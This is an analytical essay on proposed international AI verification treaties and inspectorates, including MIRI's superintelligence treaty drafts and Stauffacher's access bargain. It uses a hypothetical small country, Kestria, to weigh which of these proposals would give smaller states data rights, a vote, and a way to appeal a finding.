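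Apart Research organised the hackathon for people working on AI safety in the Global South. Teams had only 48 hours to produce a report of four to eight pages, according to *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, an account by one of its local organisers. A single coder would have had at most 22 minutes per agreement, even without sleeping or writing. The Uppsala teams also had only two days, but they mostly counted existing entries, which takes less judgement than deciding how much recourse a treaty gives. Two of those teams got the same counts.

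Part of the hackathon result is also close to true by definition. A clause that lets inspectors into a missile base gives them access and obliges the base's owner to admit them, so it raises both scores. Recourse usually needs its own clause, so its lag behind the other two is the more interesting finding. That lag is consistent with the limits on arbitration and court action in the standard safeguards agreement and the test ban treaty.

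The lag is therefore plausible, but the hackathon study adds little evidence for it. A better study would have two people code each treaty separately and compare their answers. It would also record which states each clause applies to, because a count of clauses cannot show that the Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts five countries from compulsory inspection.

### A new inspectorate with automatic alarms

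Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation that would resemble the OPCW and borrow its technical design from the test ban. A Global AI Monitoring Network would continuously collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and the use of cloud AI services, along with readings that operators chose to share. Inspectors would visit a data centre when the data looked unusual or a party asked, and would visit the most important ones routinely.

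The most original part is an alarm that would trigger a challenge inspection without any state having to make an accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states tend not to request such inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator. For example, if Kestria bought its gas from an ally of its larger neighbour, it might not report a suspicious data centre in that neighbour's territory.

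But somebody has to decide what sets off the alarm, and most alarms could be false, as in the example of the 10,000 treaty sites. When a government makes an accusation, others can at least ask for its reasons. If the alarm went off over a Kestrian data centre, Kestria would need to see the readings and the rule that triggered the alarm.

The proposal does not specify who would sit on the organisation's council, which members would see the data, who would supply the software or how a state could contest a finding. But its choice of data partly determines who would supply the tools, because records of cloud use would come largely from American companies. The US government might well be able to see those records before the inspectorate did.

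Staffing would be difficult too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI developers earn $500,000 to $3 million. Hiring 100 such engineers at the bottom of that range would cost $50 million a year, over a third of the test ban organisation's budget. The inspectorate might do better to train its own people, but many would then leave for industry unless their pay rose.

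Chennery and colleagues would begin with two-country agreements under which governments oversee AI developers, and prepare an international inspectorate for later. This plan is more realistic in the short term, but Kestria has no frontier developer, so it would have no part in the first stage. It would also join the inspectorate after the larger countries had settled on methods.

### Two versions of a treaty against superintelligence

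The most detailed drafts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. It expects that artificial superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks) would cause human extinction if developers built it with anything like current methods. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the other version.

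Both versions would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, a limit that some 2025 models exceeded. They would monitor runs above 10^22 operations and require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared facility. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025. The two versions differ most in who governs.

| Question | Website draft | Scher and colleagues |
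|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the council? | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries | The United States and China, which may admit others |
| Who sees the data? | The agency; every party gets evidence of a violation | A technical body, which must pass everything to the two powers |
| Who supplies the tools? | The agency chooses and develops them | The technical body does, subject to either power's veto |
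| Who can order a challenge inspection? | A majority of the council | Both powers together |
| How can a state contest a finding? | It answers within five days, and the council decides | A dispute process, under a council that the two powers control |

The website draft is the fairer of the two. Every party has one vote in an annual conference that sets policy and elects ten members of the council. No council member has a veto, so the elected members could send inspectors to an American or Chinese data centre even if both governments objected. But if 190 countries joined, 185 of them would share ten seats with two-year terms, and Kestria could expect to serve about once every 37 years.

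Scher and colleagues argue that their version reflects the United States' and China's lead in AI and that a small council can change the rules quickly. A challenge inspection would need both countries' consent, so each could block one on its own territory. They would still check each other, because any monitored training run would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site.

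That rule would apply everywhere. If a Kestrian university wanted to use 10^23 operations to train a modest model in its own language, it would have to wait for the two inspectors, and either could refuse. Under the website draft, the university would report its plan to the agency, which would have 30 days to object or ask for more time. The agency would have to keep the details confidential unless it found a violation.

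Under the two-party treaties in the Uppsala database, a country that sent inspectors nearly always had to accept inspections in return. Scher and colleagues would have the United States and China inspect each other, but would also extend inspections to countries that get no inspectors of their own. They also list remote switches as a possible tool for disabling chips when the council could not verify compliance. Kestria would then depend on two foreign governments to keep its computers running.

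### What refusal would cost

Both versions deny AI chips to countries that stay out, and Scher and colleagues mention economic sanctions as another way to get reluctant states to join. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft also allows "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware. A party with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could attack as a last resort. The council would review the attack, but the party would not need the council's approval beforehand.

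Suppose a larger country misread Kestria's electricity records and bombed a Kestrian data centre as a result. Kestria would already have promised not to retaliate against a measured attack of this kind or treat it as a provocation. The council could reprimand the attacker if it found the strike unjustified, but the draft does not mention compensation. Kestria could leave the treaty with twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and could still be attacked afterwards.

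The consent of a state that joined on these terms would be doubtful. The institute answers that superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, so no country can have a right to build it. If the danger is as great as the institute believes, it is a good reason to limit the right to refuse, but it does not justify leaving Kestria without a vote or an independent hearing, because neither would bring superintelligence closer.

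Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the monitoring, but they consider an uncontrolled race more dangerous because it might leave as few as one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology. That comparison supports having some agreement, and the institute's website draft shows that an agreement could spread power more widely.

The burden might also grow. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. After three years, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to less than one to give the same protection. They propose banning much AI research to prevent this. If some of that research continued anyway, inspectors would have to check ever smaller computers in ever more countries, most of which would have no seat on the council.

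### The access bargain

*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a paper for the Geneva-based ICT4Peace Foundation, proposes much narrower obligations for states. Its compulsory rules would cover only the loss of control over frontier systems and the use of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm. Stauffacher takes the idea from banking regulation after the 2008 crisis, when governments agreed on shared standards for the banks whose failure would endanger everyone and left most other regulation to each country.

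The rules would apply to models that took roughly 10^26 to 10^27 operations to train and were also well beyond the previous state of the art. This compute threshold is at least 10,000 times the level at which monitoring starts under the superintelligence treaty. The Kestrian university and nearly every developer outside a few large companies would fall far below it.

In return for accepting the rules, poorer countries would get help adapting open models to their languages and laws, shared regional computing centres, training, and money to take part in negotiations. Development banks would help pay for open models such as Switzerland's Apertus, whose makers published its training data as well as its weights. Stauffacher thinks no binding regime will win broad support without such a bargain. It follows the nuclear bargain, which many developing countries think the suppliers never honoured,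 so he wants the access to be "real, funded, and early".

The main objection is that sharing AI's benefits does not give a state any power to verify compliance. Kestria could have time on a regional computer and a good model in its own language, and still have no right to find out what its neighbour was training. Stauffacher asks the UN's scientific panel on AI to review the threshold, but does not propose an inspectorate or a right to see evidence. A country could receive everything the bargain offers and still depend on American or Chinese intelligence to know whether others were complying.

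Stauffacher could reply that people who can adapt a model can also learn to test one, and his training programme includes model evaluation. A regional computing centre could rerun part of a suspicious training run if the treaty gave it access to the data. The bargain would therefore supply some of the skills and computing power inspectors need, but the treaty would have to add the right to use them for inspections. Adding that right later would be difficult, because Kestria would already have accepted the rules and have less to bargain with.

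### What governments have asked for

At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, China's ambassador accused unnamed developed countries of seeking "technological hegemony" through "exclusive small clubs", according to CNN's *UN Secretary General embraces calls for a new UN agency on AI* (2023). Developing countries make a similar complaint about the nuclear suppliers. But China also wanted rules flexible enough for each country to regulate AI in its own way, which falls short of accepting international inspectors.

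African governments have concentrated on getting the technology. TechCabal's *Africa at the centre* (2025) reports that the G20 summit in Johannesburg launched a voluntary AI for Africa Initiative to encourage access to computing power, training and representative data. Kenya's envoy Philip Thigo has also objected to the Global South being excluded from discussions of AI safety. According to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, he called the network "timely but also late".

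*India's message clear, trade should be trusted* (Mohan, 2025) reports that Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi proposed a global compact on AI at the Johannesburg summit. He said that systems affecting life, security or public trust must be "auditable", but did not say who would audit them. The declaration from India's AI summit in February 2026, which 88 countries and organisations endorsed, calls for a Trusted AI Commons of shared tools and benchmarks. The commons would be voluntary, according to Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems*.

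The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, produced a proposal to link existing initiatives in a "Dialogue of Dialogues" without creating a supranational regulator. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) reports that Costa Rica suggested minimum compatibility between national systems by 2027, including shared terms, comparable risk categories and tests in several languages. These common standards would help an inspectorate, since countries cannot compare findings if they measure different things. Chatham House also warns that the approach cannot bind the United States or China.

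In November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* quotes his call for "independent and credible oversight". Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* adds that he wants independent tests of advanced models and reports of serious incidents across borders. But according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. Without a treaty, an overseer would have no right to enter a data centre.

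The summit's co-host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados, made the most concrete demands of any small state. She wants buyers of AI to have an emergency switch, so that her government could stop a system it had bought, and she wants AI companies to pay if their agents hack a Barbadian bank. Scher and colleagues would also allow a switch, but the United States and China would control it. Mottley's switch would protect Barbados from a product it used, but would give it no information about models in other countries.

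Gill also counted the signatories of two other declarations. He found that 17 states and ten AI developers had signed the Paris Call, which President Emmanuel Macron launched in November, and that 32 states and the European Commission had signed a Norwegian and Finnish call for control of frontier models. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the Paris text promises outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines. Neither the United States nor China was among the Paris Call's first signatories.

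Britain hopes to bring them in through the G20, which it will chair in 2027. Its proposed Manchester Compact would keep humans in control of AI, require developers to report risks and incidents, let independent experts assess how companies manage those risks, and direct AI towards public benefit. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that the prime minister wants agreement by the Manchester summit of 27 and 28 November 2027. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to propose technical standards much sooner. Having these early could speed up the work, but the other members would be discussing a British draft.

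In September 2026 every G20 member backed the American "Carolina Principles", according to US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* describes them as non-binding guidelines that ask governments to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI. An international inspectorate would be hard to reconcile with that advice, though governments could easily abandon the guidelines.

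None of these African, Latin American or Asian statements includes a request for a right to inspect or to see the evidence. One likely reason is that there is no agreement to verify yet, while the lack of computing power is already a problem. Another is limited capacity. Gill cited World Bank figures of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones, and a government without such a team has more urgent needs than a seat on an AI council. Waiting is still risky, because the non-aligned countries got free analysis into the test ban by arguing for it while the text could still be changed.

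### Six guarantees and the proposals that contain them

Taken together, the proposals contain parts of six guarantees that would give Kestria a real share in verification.

| Guarantee | What Kestria could do with it | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Data rights | Check the evidence behind a finding | Website draft, once the agency finds a violation |
| Shared designs | Examine or copy the checking tools | Trusted AI Commons, for voluntary tools and benchmarks |
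| Training | Employ analysts who understand the evidence | Stauffacher's bargain; Guterres's plans; website draft, if donors pay |
| Funding | Take part without paying as much as a rich country | Website draft, through UN-style contributions; Guterres's proposed fund |
| Regional centres | Share computers and experts with its neighbours | Stauffacher's bargain; the UN's existing network |
| Appeal | Have someone outside the council review a finding | None of them |

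The right to data would be easiest to extend. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 of the IAEA's tools and rated a database of published information among the most practical for AI. The database would hold company announcements, patents, research papers and chip shipping records, and researchers could build it without any government's permission. If they made it public, Kestria could search it as freely as the United States could. But it would have no records of secret training runs, so Kestria would still need a treaty right to the inspectors' own evidence.

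The Delhi commons does not offer enough to support shared designs. Its benchmarks test what a model can do, but they cannot show that a network device in a data centre works as claimed. To check that, Kestria's engineers would have to examine the device alongside the great powers' engineers, as in the Oxford scheme for joint verification.

Funding is the least certain of the six. Guterres has proposed a capacity-building fund with about $3 billion in initial pledges, but Berliner Zeitung notes that the summit's declaration names no donors. The compulsory contributions in the website draft would be more dependable. Scher and colleagues propose that only the council's members pay. That would save Kestria money but leave the inspectors dependent on the two governments that already control them.

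The regional centres partly exist. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that the UN supports a network of 27 centres of excellence in five regions. They build AI skills and could also teach verification. Several small countries could share a team of analysts at one centre. The centres could also test models in local languages, which several governments want for reasons other than verification.

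An appeal would probably cost the least. Under the standard safeguards agreement, lesser disputes can already go to a panel in which each side names one arbitrator and those two choose a third. An AI treaty could let a similar panel review any finding that a state had broken the rules, with access to the evidence and help from a technical expert from a regional centre. The great powers would object that a cheating state could use the appeal to gain time. To prevent this, the treaty could keep the disputed chips switched off during the review and give the panel 30 days to decide. It could also make the inspectorate pay for the lost computing time if the state won.
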